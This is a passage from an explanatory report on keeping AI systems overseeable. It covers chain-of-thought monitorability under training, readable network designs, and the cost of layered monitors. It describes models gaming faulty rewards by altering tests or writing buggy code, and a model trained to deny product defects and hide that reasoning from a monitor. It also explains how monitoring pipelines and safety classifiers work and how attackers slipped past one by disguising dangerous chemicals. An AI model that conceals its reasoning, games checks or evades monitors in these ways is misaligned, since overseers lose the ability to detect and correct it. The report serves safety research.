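These rewards were more perverse than most real mistakes, because they encouraged disobedience every time. A simple word count would also have caught the first violation. The comparison task is a better warning, because each verdict in favour of Gemini looks reasonable by itself. Neither the CoT nor a single answer reveals the bias, so a reviewer would have to examine many verdicts together.

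Developers can't verify every task perfectly, so Yan and Hewitt looked for a way to make the reward visible to the model. They took attempts with high and low scores from different points in training and asked a language model to guess what the reward favoured. To choose among its guesses, they put each one in the prompt of an untrained model and kept the one that raised the model's score. They then trained a model with that guess in its prompt.

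This improved monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. On the coding task, one CoT included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution." The model still pursues the wrong reward, so the developer also has to repair it, but the description helps locate the fault. The method requires substantial extra work. It needs attempts from one training run before it can produce the description for the next, and generating and testing the guesses adds more work.

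### Training on text from earlier models

Developers often train new models on text from older ones because it is cheaper and more plentiful than human writing. According to OpenAI's lifecycle study, training on this text can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

Redwood Research raises a more direct concern. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of their predecessors, so if accidental grading did teach GPT-5.4 Thinking to leave something out of its CoT, a successor could learn the same omission even if no grader ever saw the successor's own CoT. In a comment on the review, one reader suggested that training on CoTs from a perfectly monitorable model could also cause problems, because the new model might learn that its reasoning should look presentable.

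Model-written documents can affect a model even if they contain no bad examples. Reilly Haskins and colleagues (2026) devised an experiment that Anwar's team reproduced. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's CoT and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found reasoning about concealment. None of the documents showed the model how to disguise its reasoning, and no RL put pressure on its CoT.

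When a conversation involved a defect, the model explicitly denied it 0.7% of the time before this training and 55.6% of the time afterwards. A monitor caught 39.5% of the later denials. The documents were written to teach concealment, so the denials were expected. The result matters for monitoring because a description of the monitor was enough to make the model's reasoning less open.

A developer could remove documents about monitoring from its training data, but this would remove much of the published research on AI safety and make the model less useful to people in the field. Habits inherited from earlier models' outputs are harder to remove, because the developer would have to record which model produced each example and pay to replace the examples if that model turned out to have a problem. Redwood is moderately concerned that flaws will be hard to fix once they have entered the data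 for later models.

### When ordinary training helps

RL doesn't always make monitoring harder. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small open models with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and no reward for the content of the CoT. They used problems in mathematics, code and science, and instruction-following tasks, which test whether a model keeps to the constraints in a prompt. During training they measured how well a monitor could detect the influence of planted hints. The changes in g-mean², averaged over both models and several kinds of test, were:

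| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. The table overstates this somewhat, because the early column uses the best of several noisy measurements and the later column starts from that peak. The gains also depended heavily on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science reduced its monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on code.

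Models that reasoned better weren't reliably easier to monitor. In some cases monitorability fell as performance rose, so a developer can't assume that better performance will bring better monitorability. Allowing longer attempts during training could improve performance while limiting monitorability, and very hard problems produced almost no gain.

Instruction-following tasks also helped when they came last. After 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, another 600 steps on these tasks raised Qwen3-4B's best score to 0.639, compared with 0.542 without them. Mixing all four kinds from the start gave 0.633 with a third less training, so the order made little difference for that model. The smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher when the tasks came last (0.566) than with the mixture (0.500).

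These tasks are fairly easy to add for a developer that already runs RL, since a program can often check whether an answer obeys a word limit. But training on them alone didn't improve general capability the way the other data did, so they use computation that could have gone towards making the model more capable.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to less varied responses and greater attention to the prompt. They did not find that answers depended more on the CoT. The greater attention to the prompt helps reconcile their results with Yan and Hewitt's. A model that attends closely to the prompt is more likely to mention a hint placed there. But if the influence comes from a faulty reward that the prompt never mentions, closer attention only leads the model to discuss the official instructions more. The improvement may therefore be limited to influences that appear in the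 prompt.

### Paying for readable text

Some developers have rewarded readability directly. DeepSeek-R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, often mixed languages in its CoT. When training R1, released in January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek therefore added a reward equal to the share of CoT words in the intended language. For an English question, a CoT with 900 English words out of 1,000 earned a reward of 0.9. DeepSeek reported that this slightly reduced performance, but kept the reward because people found the text easier to read.

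Although this reward scores the CoT, it gives the model little reason to hide misconduct, because a plan to cheat gets the full reward if it is in English. It also does nothing to make the model write such a plan down. DeepSeek also used a harmlessness reward that covered both the reasoning and the answer, which is much closer to the kind of grading Baker and colleagues warned about.

In a 2024 experiment at OpenAI, researchers trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. In some rounds they trained the large model to write convincing wrong solutions instead, and the small model learned to distinguish these from correct ones. The training made the large model's solutions easier for people to check under time pressure, but it improved accuracy less than training only for correctness did. The researchers called this difference a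 legibility tax. They measured it on the solutions that the model presents to readers, so it is only a rough guide to how large the tax would be for a readable CoT.

### Mutual information as a reward

A developer could instead reward the model whenever a monitor correctly predicts its behavior from the CoT. Anwar and colleagues report that earlier attempts produced limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a bare "right" or "wrong" doesn't show the model how to change its text. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explores combining rewards from a fixed monitor with a check of the outcome. It also describes an alternative that uses a frozen copy of the original model. The model being trained answers questions with and without a planted influence, and the frozen copy, given private information about the task, scores each token of the response. Developers using methods like these have to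 decide in advance what the monitor should look for.

Anwar and colleagues wanted a reward that would also help with misconduct nobody had thought of, and chose mutual information. If X is the prompt, Z the CoT and O the output, it is:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives how much reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output, once the prompt is known. Suppose the billing agent is equally likely to fix the code or alter the test, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its CoT always makes the choice clear, the mutual information is one bit. If the CoT only shifts the odds to 90:10 one way or the other, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the CoT reads the same either way, the mutual information is zero.

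To turn this into a reward, the researchers sample several attempts at each prompt and calculate how probable each answer is after each of the CoTs:

reward = (1 / answer length) × log (probability after its own CoT / average probability after all the CoTs)

For example, the agent might make four attempts and alter the test in one. The probability of that attempt's answer is 0.8 given its own CoT and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 given the others, for an average of 0.3. The ratio of 0.8 to this average is about 2.7, which gives a reward of 1.4 bits before dividing by the answer's length. If all four CoTs were equally vague, the ratio would be 1 and the reward zero. The agent can get a higher reward by writing a CoT that distinguishes what it is about to do from what it might have done.

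The researchers cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group to concentrate training on the least informative CoTs. CoTs in the top quarter all receive the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by making an already clear CoT clearer.

The model that writes the CoT also calculates the probabilities, so it could exploit the reward by inventing a private code. For example, it might begin with "Let me look" before an honest repair and "Let me see" before tampering, which would make its actions easy for the model to predict but wouldn't help anyone else. The training therefore adds a penalty if the model starts to give different answers after the same CoT. Since "Let me see" did not originally lead to tampering, giving it that meaning would trigger the penalty.

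The model can still write different CoTs under this penalty, and doing so can change its behavior. It can score better either by stating in its CoT that it is altering the test or by switching to a clear CoT that leads to an honest repair. The reward doesn't favour either route, so any improvement in conduct depends on which one is easier for the model.

### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose CoTs had become less informative. The first was the compressed GPT-OSS-120B, which had lost legibility and coverage under a length penalty. On science questions, the extra training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, which the training did not include, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

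The second was the small programming model that had learned to evade its monitor:

| Model | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Cheats flagged | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Mutual information alone gave the lowest rate of cheating, but largely because about two-thirds of the model's programs were neither cheats nor correct. On these figures, only about a quarter of the monitor's alerts would be real cheats, compared with more than three-quarters with the penalty. The monitor missed nearly half of the cheats with mutual information alone, and 63% with the penalty.

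The third was the reproduction of Haskins's customer-support model. After 700 training steps with the penalty, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%. The model was still far less honest than it had been before the synthetic documents. When trained without the penalty, it disclosed every defect in the test. The penalty had protected the programming model, but here it limited the recovery by keeping the model closer to the dishonest behavior it started with. A developer has to choose the strength of the penalty without knowing how much of the existing behavior is worth preserving.

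The researchers also trained undamaged models. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they asked monitors to predict from part of a CoT whether the model's response to a harmful request would be safe. On HarmBench, a monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A probe, which reads the model's activations instead of the text, improved from 71.4% to 80.2%. Gains on the other two benchmarks were smaller. The probe's improvement suggests that the training affected more than the wording of the CoT.

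### What the extra training costs

The effect on capability was mild in the tests that measured it. After recovering from compression, GPT-OSS-120B did as well as before or better on a broad exam and on competition mathematics. Anwar and colleagues didn't find the usual loss of accuracy from making reasoning more readable on those two tests, but the programming results show that the method can damage performance without the constraint.

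Training takes more computation than ordinary RL with the same number of attempts. The researchers describe the additional sampling as minimal, since GRPO already produces several attempts per prompt. But the model also has to score every answer after every CoT, which means 64 combinations for a group of eight. With CoTs of 2,000 tokens and answers of 200, generating the group takes 17,600 tokens. Scoring the combinations means processing 12,800 answer tokens if the software reuses its cached work on the CoTs, or about 141,000 tokens if it reprocesses the CoT for every combination. Scoring is much faster than generating the same number of tokens because the model can process existing text in parallel.

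The larger cost may come after release, because the method tends to lengthen the CoT. With the looser of two settings, the average CoT of the uncompressed GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science questions grew from 71 sentences to 115. If the sentences stayed the same length, the inference cost of reasoning would rise by about 60%.

To see what the longer text added, the researchers looked for passages that noticeably changed the probability of the model's final answer. The share of CoTs with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A company would pay for many more words of reasoning per answer, with little evidence that the answers depended more on that reasoning. The compressed version was better value. It went from 24 sentences to 35 and still cost far less than the original.

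### Whether the gains would last

Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the improvement would survive later training. There is good reason to doubt it, because the method changes the model's habits but not the incentives in later training. A new length penalty would again reward the model for cutting any reasoning the answer doesn't need, and a new faulty reward could again teach it behaviour that it never mentions in its CoT.

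A developer could make monitorability training the last stage before release. Xiong and colleagues' late instruction-following stage suggests that this order can work, at least in small models. But the developer would have to repeat the stage after every update, and each repetition could disturb the results of earlier training, such as the model's refusal to help with dangerous requests.

Another possibility is to include the reward throughout RL, as Anwar and other colleagues did in an earlier paper. They combined mutual information with a task reward and a reward from a monitor to prevent the CoT from deteriorating. Both pressures would then act on the model at once, but the developer would pay for the extra scoring over the whole run.

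Either way, the developer has to measure monitorability between stages to find out what reduced it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. If it finds a sudden drop after one stage, it can repeat that stage from a saved checkpoint, which takes much less work than searching the entire run for the cause once the model is finished.

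Larger models pose a different difficulty, because a strong model may settle on an answer in its activations and then write a CoT that states it. That CoT would earn a high reward for mutual information and would help a monitor predict what the model is about to do, but the model wouldn't need the text to reach its answer and could stop writing it later. The largest model in the experiments was an open model with 120 billion parameters.

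A capable model might also learn to write informative CoTs only on prompts that resemble the training. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can rule this out. They tested whether their method gave GPT-OSS-120B more control over its CoT and found no meaningful increase on science questions after accounting for length. To learn whether the gains last, a company could train one of two copies of a leading model for monitorability, put both through the same further RL, and compare how well a monitor detects each copy's misconduct on unfamiliar tasks.

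## Networks whose internal workings are easier to read

Training can make a chain of thought (CoT) more informative, but that won't help a monitor once a model can do the dangerous part of a task without writing out its reasoning. The model still has to compute activations for every token, so a developer could try to make those readable instead. Researchers have built two kinds of language model for this. One is far easier to trace than an ordinary network but takes hundreds of times more compute to run. The other needs much less compute, but people can read only part of it.

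### Why one unit takes part in many concepts

In an ordinary network, an engineer can rarely find a single unit that becomes active when the billing agent's reasoning involves tampering with a test. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by storing each concept as a pattern across many units and letting the patterns overlap.

Suppose two units store three concepts. The network could represent "invoice" as (1, 0), "rounding" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "test file" as (−0.5, −0.87). If the first unit reads −0.5, the text might concern rounding or a test file, and only the second unit shows which. If all three concepts occur together, the patterns add up to (0, 0), as though none were present. The network can tolerate this because most concepts are absent from most text. But a person who inspects one unit sees a mixture of unrelated concepts,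 and real layers have thousands of units.

### Cutting most of the connections

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made it harder for a model to spread a concept across many units. After each training update, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. Training starts with a full network, and the limit tightens over roughly the first half. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survives. A unit with so few connections cannot read a concept spread over thousands of others, so the model performs better if each concept has a few units of its own.

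Most of the models had eight layers with a width of 2,048 and could process only 256 tokens at a time. The researchers trained them on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

To judge readability, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and connections) that could still do each task with every other unit frozen at its average value. A circuit had to give the right token a probability of about 86% on average. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, which suggests that the model was using it.

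The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, the part of a layer that takes information from earlier tokens, uses the first unit to find the opening mark. It then copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which closing mark the model writes.

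A circuit for closing nested lists provided a stronger test, because the explanation of how it worked predicted a new mistake instead of only fitting known behaviour. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that explanation was right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model leave out a closing bracket. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

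However, Gao and colleagues analyzed by hand three circuits that they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. Even the bracket circuit's six main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network. An explanation of why the billing agent changed a test would be far larger. Freezing units at their averages is also a fairly lenient check. The researchers acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter one, which replaces supposedly irrelevant values with others from real text.

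Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and inference as ordinary models of comparable ability. If prices rose in proportion, the $0.04 task in the earlier inference example would cost between $4 and $40. Much of the gap comes from hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but scattered weights have to run on its other circuits, which can do only about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability.

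Later work supports the claim about readability but not the one about scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. The ordinary pretrained model used for comparison, Pythia-70m, has only 70 million parameters.

A company could use a sparse model to study an ordinary model instead of running the sparse one in its product. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translated activations between the two at every layer. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. The effect was weaker in a second task. They suggest building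 sparse companions for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take far less computation than covering everything a leading model does.

### Routing predictions through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named in advance, then uses them to produce its output. Researchers first used the design for classification. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extended it to generating text. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) reported models with up to 3 billion parameters and over 700 concepts that predicted protein sequences about as well as ordinary models did.

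Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. Like DiffusionGemma, it is a diffusion model, and it fills in masked tokens one block at a time. Before training Steerling-8B, the team used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a classifier to mark which concepts appeared in each passage of the training text.

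Most of Steerling is an ordinary transformer. The new part sits between the last layer and the choice of token, and splits the final hidden state h into three pieces:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own learned vector, which the model multiplies by its estimate of how strongly the concept is present. The roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts are patterns the model learns without labels. Because the last step is linear, the score for any candidate token is the sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. If the billing agent were about to write "12.05", "unit testing" might add 2.0 to the score, "currency rounding" 1.0, the unnamed concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. A monitor could see that "unit testing" supplied 40% of the total.

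The three pieces would add up exactly to h even if the concepts were meaningless, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. Steerling's training therefore randomly drops part of the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. In the finished model, concepts account for 89% of the size of the contributions to token scores. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share from named concepts could be much lower.

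The split also explains only the network's final step. If the agent had already decided to tamper by the middle of the network, the module would show which concepts favoured the next token but not how the agent reached that decision. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to have made the whole model understandable.

### How readable the concepts are

Guide Labs checked its concept names with a blind study. People saw words characteristic of a concept and rated possible names from 1 to 5. The machine-written names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of closely related concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the words, but the study didn't test what the model does with the concepts.

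An AI judge compared each concept's name with the tokens its vector favoured most, and gave an average score of 3.81 out of 5. The judge was the same Mistral model that wrote the original tags, so it may have overrated concepts that matched its own way of categorising text. A concept can also encode more than its name suggests. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" might also encode gender.

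Another test is to strengthen a concept and see whether the text changes to match. On a scale of 0 to 2, the resulting text scored 1.25 for how clearly the concept appeared and 1.06 for writing quality. The combined score was about the same as researchers had obtained from an earlier checkpoint by naming the concept in the prompt. The vectors influence the output in roughly the intended way, but less precisely than would be desirable for monitoring.

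The choice of concepts also matters, because most describe what a document is about. The concept "unit testing" would be active whether a repair was honest or dishonest, so a monitor of the billing agent needs a concept closer to "changing a test to hide a fault".

### What Steerling gives up

Adding the module is cheap. It makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters, a share that shrinks as the network grows. Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens with a classifier of 0.6 billion parameters would take about 2% as much computation as training the model. The loss in ability is harder to measure. These are average benchmark scores for Steerling and other open models:

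| Model | Base version, seven benchmarks | After instruction training, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores about 11% below the average of the others, which matches Guide Labs' description of it as within roughly 10%. After instruction training, the gap grows to 26%. But the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so readability does not account for the whole gap.

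Guide Labs isolated the effect of the module by training much smaller models with and without it on the same data. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow, but the largest of these runs used about 1/250 of Steerling's computation. The fitted curves also imply that very large models would predict text better with the module than without it, which is hard to believe, and the uncertainty ranges are wide. The curves are therefore a poor basis for estimating the penalty in a leading model.

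A more direct sign of a trade-off came when Guide Labs tried removing the remainder, which would force every prediction through the concepts. The model lost enough capability that Guide Labs put the remainder back. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a strict bottleneck can discard information that the task needs but the chosen concepts don't cover. Steerling limits this loss by letting the remainder carry information that has no named concept, but the remainder could also carry a plan to deceive.

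### Reading an ordinary model after training

A developer can avoid the penalty of a more readable design by keeping the network's usual design and applying interpretability tools after training. Training a probe requires only examples of the behaviour it should detect. Developers can also train a second language model to describe the network's activations in words. These descriptions are easier to use than a probe's score, but they can be fluent and wrong, since the second model may infer them from context rather than from what the activations contain.

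Madsen and colleagues object that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. They also cite 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once. In that work, training autoencoders from different random starting values produced different features, and random versions did as well as trained ones on some tests. Guide Labs is promoting an alternative, but these are real weaknesses if the aim is to explain a model.

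A probe that reliably separates tampering from honest repairs on new cases is a useful monitor even if the pattern it reads plays no part in the agent's decision. In Anwar and colleagues' tests, a probe predicted unsafe responses more accurately than monitors that read part of the chain of thought. But a pattern that is only correlated with the behavior may disappear when the model or the task changes.

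Engineers have to refit and recheck these tools for every new model, because training can store the same concept in a different pattern each time. Readable designs remove only some of this work. Steerling's successor could keep the same list of names, but it would learn new vectors for them, and someone would have to check that the names still fitted. Further training can also undo some of the separation between concepts. During instruction training, Guide Labs' measure of overlap between the named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, although two of its other measures improved.

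### Whether these methods are mature enough

In their May 2026 report on the loss of oversight, Taylor and colleagues recommended that developers invest in emerging techniques as fallbacks. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes these techniques as "not yet mature enough to compensate" for the expected erosion of current ones. This assessment covers emerging techniques in general, not only white-box ones, and AISI counts probes among the techniques developers already use. AISI also warns that future models may not keep the internal representations that people can currently interpret, so white-box methods could weaken along with CoT monitoring.

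Steerling and the work on individual weights both came later, and neither gives much reason to change that judgement. They show that people can read more of a network than before, but not that a monitor can use what it reads to catch an agent misbehaving. Guide Labs also trained Steerling only as far as supervised fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning (RL) that produces today's reasoning models and agents.

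To test a readable design at frontier scale, a company could train a leading model with and without it, using the same data, computation and RL. Comparing the two versions on ordinary benchmarks would directly measure the design's performance penalty. Engineers could also teach both versions to tamper with tests in rare circumstances, then ask a separate team for each version to detect the tampering using only the model's internals. The team with the ordinary version should have the best available probes and extra computing time equivalent to the readable design's penalty. If the team with the readable version still caught more tampering at the same false positive rate, the design would be worth the penalty.

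The company would also have to test whether the model stays readable when training rewards or penalises the concepts it uses. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model for the concepts it uses to make decisions. This resembles grading the CoT and could have the same drawback. A model penalised whenever its "deception" concept became active might learn to carry the same information in unnamed concepts. To check for this, testers could deliberately apply that penalty, then remove the unnamed concepts and the remainder and see whether the misconduct stops.

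## Running the monitors: computing and staff

Until networks with readable internals can match ordinary ones, developers have to watch ordinary models with existing monitors, which takes computing power and people. A large developer's agents write far more than its employees could read, and having a second model read all of it could cost about as much as running the agents. Some developers therefore use layers of monitors, in which a cheap one screens most of the traffic and more expensive ones check only what it forwards.

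### One session, layer by layer

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Suppose this system is monitoring the billing agent when it changes the expected total in a test file. The probes check the agent's activations as it works. The session goes to the reviewer if the probes flag it or if it is in the random 5% sample of unflagged activity.

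If the reviewer finds the edit suspicious, the investigating agent takes over. According to NDTV Profit, it can read transcripts from the monitored agent's earlier context windows (the text a model can take in at once). It can also write and run code in an isolated environment, for instance to check whether the invoice total should be 12.50. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need someone to intervene, and another for behaviour that researchers may want to study.

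For sensitive work, such as evaluations and training runs, a further automated step compares the transcript with network logs and records of past incidents to determine whether to alert a person. A doctored test would probably go to the researchers, while a sandbox escape would go to a human responder.

Some traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. This includes the reinforcement learning (RL) runs for OpenAI's most capable models and employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they would flag so much of this traffic that screening it would save little. The reviewer reads these sessions after each turn, and again each time the agent condenses its history because its context window is filling up. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

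A reviewer that checks an agent frequently may have to read the same text many times. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the post, the reviewer sees the same context the agent had when it acted. If a session has ten turns of 10,000 tokens each, a reviewer that rereads the session from the beginning after each turn reads 550,000 tokens instead of 100,000. Caching removes most of the extra cost. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges customers $0.40 per million cached input tokens instead of the usual $8, and at those prices the 450,000 repeated tokens cost as much as 22,500 new ones.

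### The price of a session

The average cost of monitoring a session with three automated layers is:

cost per session = c₀ + f₁c₁ + f₁f₂c₂

Here c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of probing, reviewing and investigating one session. The share of all sessions that reach the reviewer is f₁, and the share of reviewed sessions that reach the investigator is f₂.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs one million agent sessions that cost $1 each. The probes flag 2% of them, or 20,000. The random sample adds 5% of the other 980,000, or 49,000. The reviewer reads all 69,000 of these sessions and passes 1% of them to the investigator.

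| Layer | Sessions | Cost per session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 1,000,000 | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| Reviewer | 69,000 | $0.10 | $6,900 |
| Investigator | 690 | $5.00 | $3,450 |
| All layers | | | $11,350 |

Monitoring adds about 1.1% to the running cost. If the company dropped the probes and had the reviewer read everything, and the reviewer still passed on 1% for investigation, the reviews would cost $100,000 and the investigations $50,000, adding 15% in total.

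Traffic that skips the probes can therefore account for most of the monitoring cost. If a fifth of the sessions skipped them, those sessions would cost $30,000 to monitor and the rest about $9,000, raising the overall figure to 3.9%. OpenAI hasn't published the proportions, but the expensive category is broad. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers all internal Codex traffic, and every RL run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

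The random sample is also expensive for what it catches. In the example it accounts for $7,350 of the $11,350, assuming the reviewer passes sampled sessions on as often as flagged ones. If the probes missed 20 bad sessions, the sample would contain only one of them on average. However, Diario TI notes that OpenAI is still finding out whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. Without the sample, OpenAI would have little way to estimate how much the probes miss.

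Screening saves money partly by letting some misconduct through. Suppose 100 of the million sessions are bad, and each layer catches 90% of the bad sessions it checks. The probes and the random sample send about 90 to the reviewer, which passes on 81, and the investigator confirms 73. If every session went to the reviewer instead, the investigator would confirm 81. Catching those eight or so additional bad sessions would cost an extra $138,650, or roughly $18,000 each. That would be well worth it for an agent breaking out of its sandbox, but hard to justify for one altered test in a billing program.

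In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) advise companies to choose what to monitor based on risk. They object that companies currently choose based on engineering budgets. In their view, an agent that checks loan applications for compliance deserves closer monitoring than one that summarises meetings.

### Measured overheads

The best published measurements come from a related problem, stopping people from misusing chatbots. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are language models trained on examples generated from a written set of rules, and they check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, even after the team switched them to a smaller model. They also raised the refusal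 rate by 0.38 percentage points, or only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones.

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers checked prompts and replies separately. Attackers could get past it by, for example, having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that the reply looked harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together. This was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computing power.

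They then added a smaller classifier in front, which cost about a third as much to run and passed on roughly 10% of exchanges. This version fits the formula well. If the larger classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Because most of the cost was now in the first stage, the team replaced the small classifier with a probe to save more. They also had the second stage combine a probe with a language model.

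| Version | How it checks an exchange | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads both together | About 36% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | A small one reads everything, a large one about 10% | About 7% |
| Probe first | A probe checks everything, then a probe and a language model check what it flags | Just under 1% |

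Only the first figure is a direct measurement. The others are calculated from the reported ratios: the exchange classifier used 1.5 times as much computing as the first version, and the last two systems used 5.4 and 40 times less than the exchange classifier. These figures are rough because Anthropic changed the model it was protecting along the way, but Srikumar and Nguyen also put the final overhead at about 1%. Layering explains only part of the two-classifier version's 5.4-fold reduction. A newer second-stage classifier with a more efficient pipeline would have cut computing threefold by itself, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the other changes.

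The savings don't seem to have weakened the defence. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the first version, 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, and 5 in 569,000 against the two classifiers in sequence. The last two rates are almost equal, though both are based on very few cases. Over 1,700 hours of testing, no single technique got detailed answers to all eight target questions from the version with probes. That version flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

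*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings at Google DeepMind for probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as language-model monitors that performed equally well, because they use activations the monitored model has already computed. Using a language model as capable as the monitored one to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

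Google DeepMind's layers work differently from OpenAI's. The probe clears prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores. Only the uncertain prompts in between go to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, Flash must have done only about a fiftieth of the computing it would have done alone. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave the lowest error rate of all, but the error bars are wide.

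These figures are encouraging for agent monitoring but don't apply to it directly. The Gemini probes check only what the user writes, and a request for an attack can usually be recognised from its content alone. The billing agent's edit is suspicious only because of what else happened in the session, so a probe may have to flag more sessions to catch it. If the probes in the earlier example flagged 10% of sessions instead of 2%, the cost would double to about 2.3%.

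Long sessions are also a problem. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that training on long prompts cost over ten times as much for similar results. They redesigned the probes to respond to the most suspicious passages instead of averaging over the whole text, which improved detection without training on long prompts. But none of their methods did much to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to the monitor.

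Replacing the reviewer with a cheaper model also saves money but reduces detection. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors caught significantly more when they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol than on the smaller Terra and Luna models. OpenAI gives no detection rates, and says part of Sol's lead came from instructions its engineers had tuned for Sol.

### How long a check takes

Anthropic's classifiers check a reply as the model writes it, so they can stop it partway through. An agent monitor could similarly approve each action before the agent takes it. But if a session contains 200 tool calls and each approval takes three seconds, the user waits an extra ten minutes. During training, the same wait would leave expensive chips idle.

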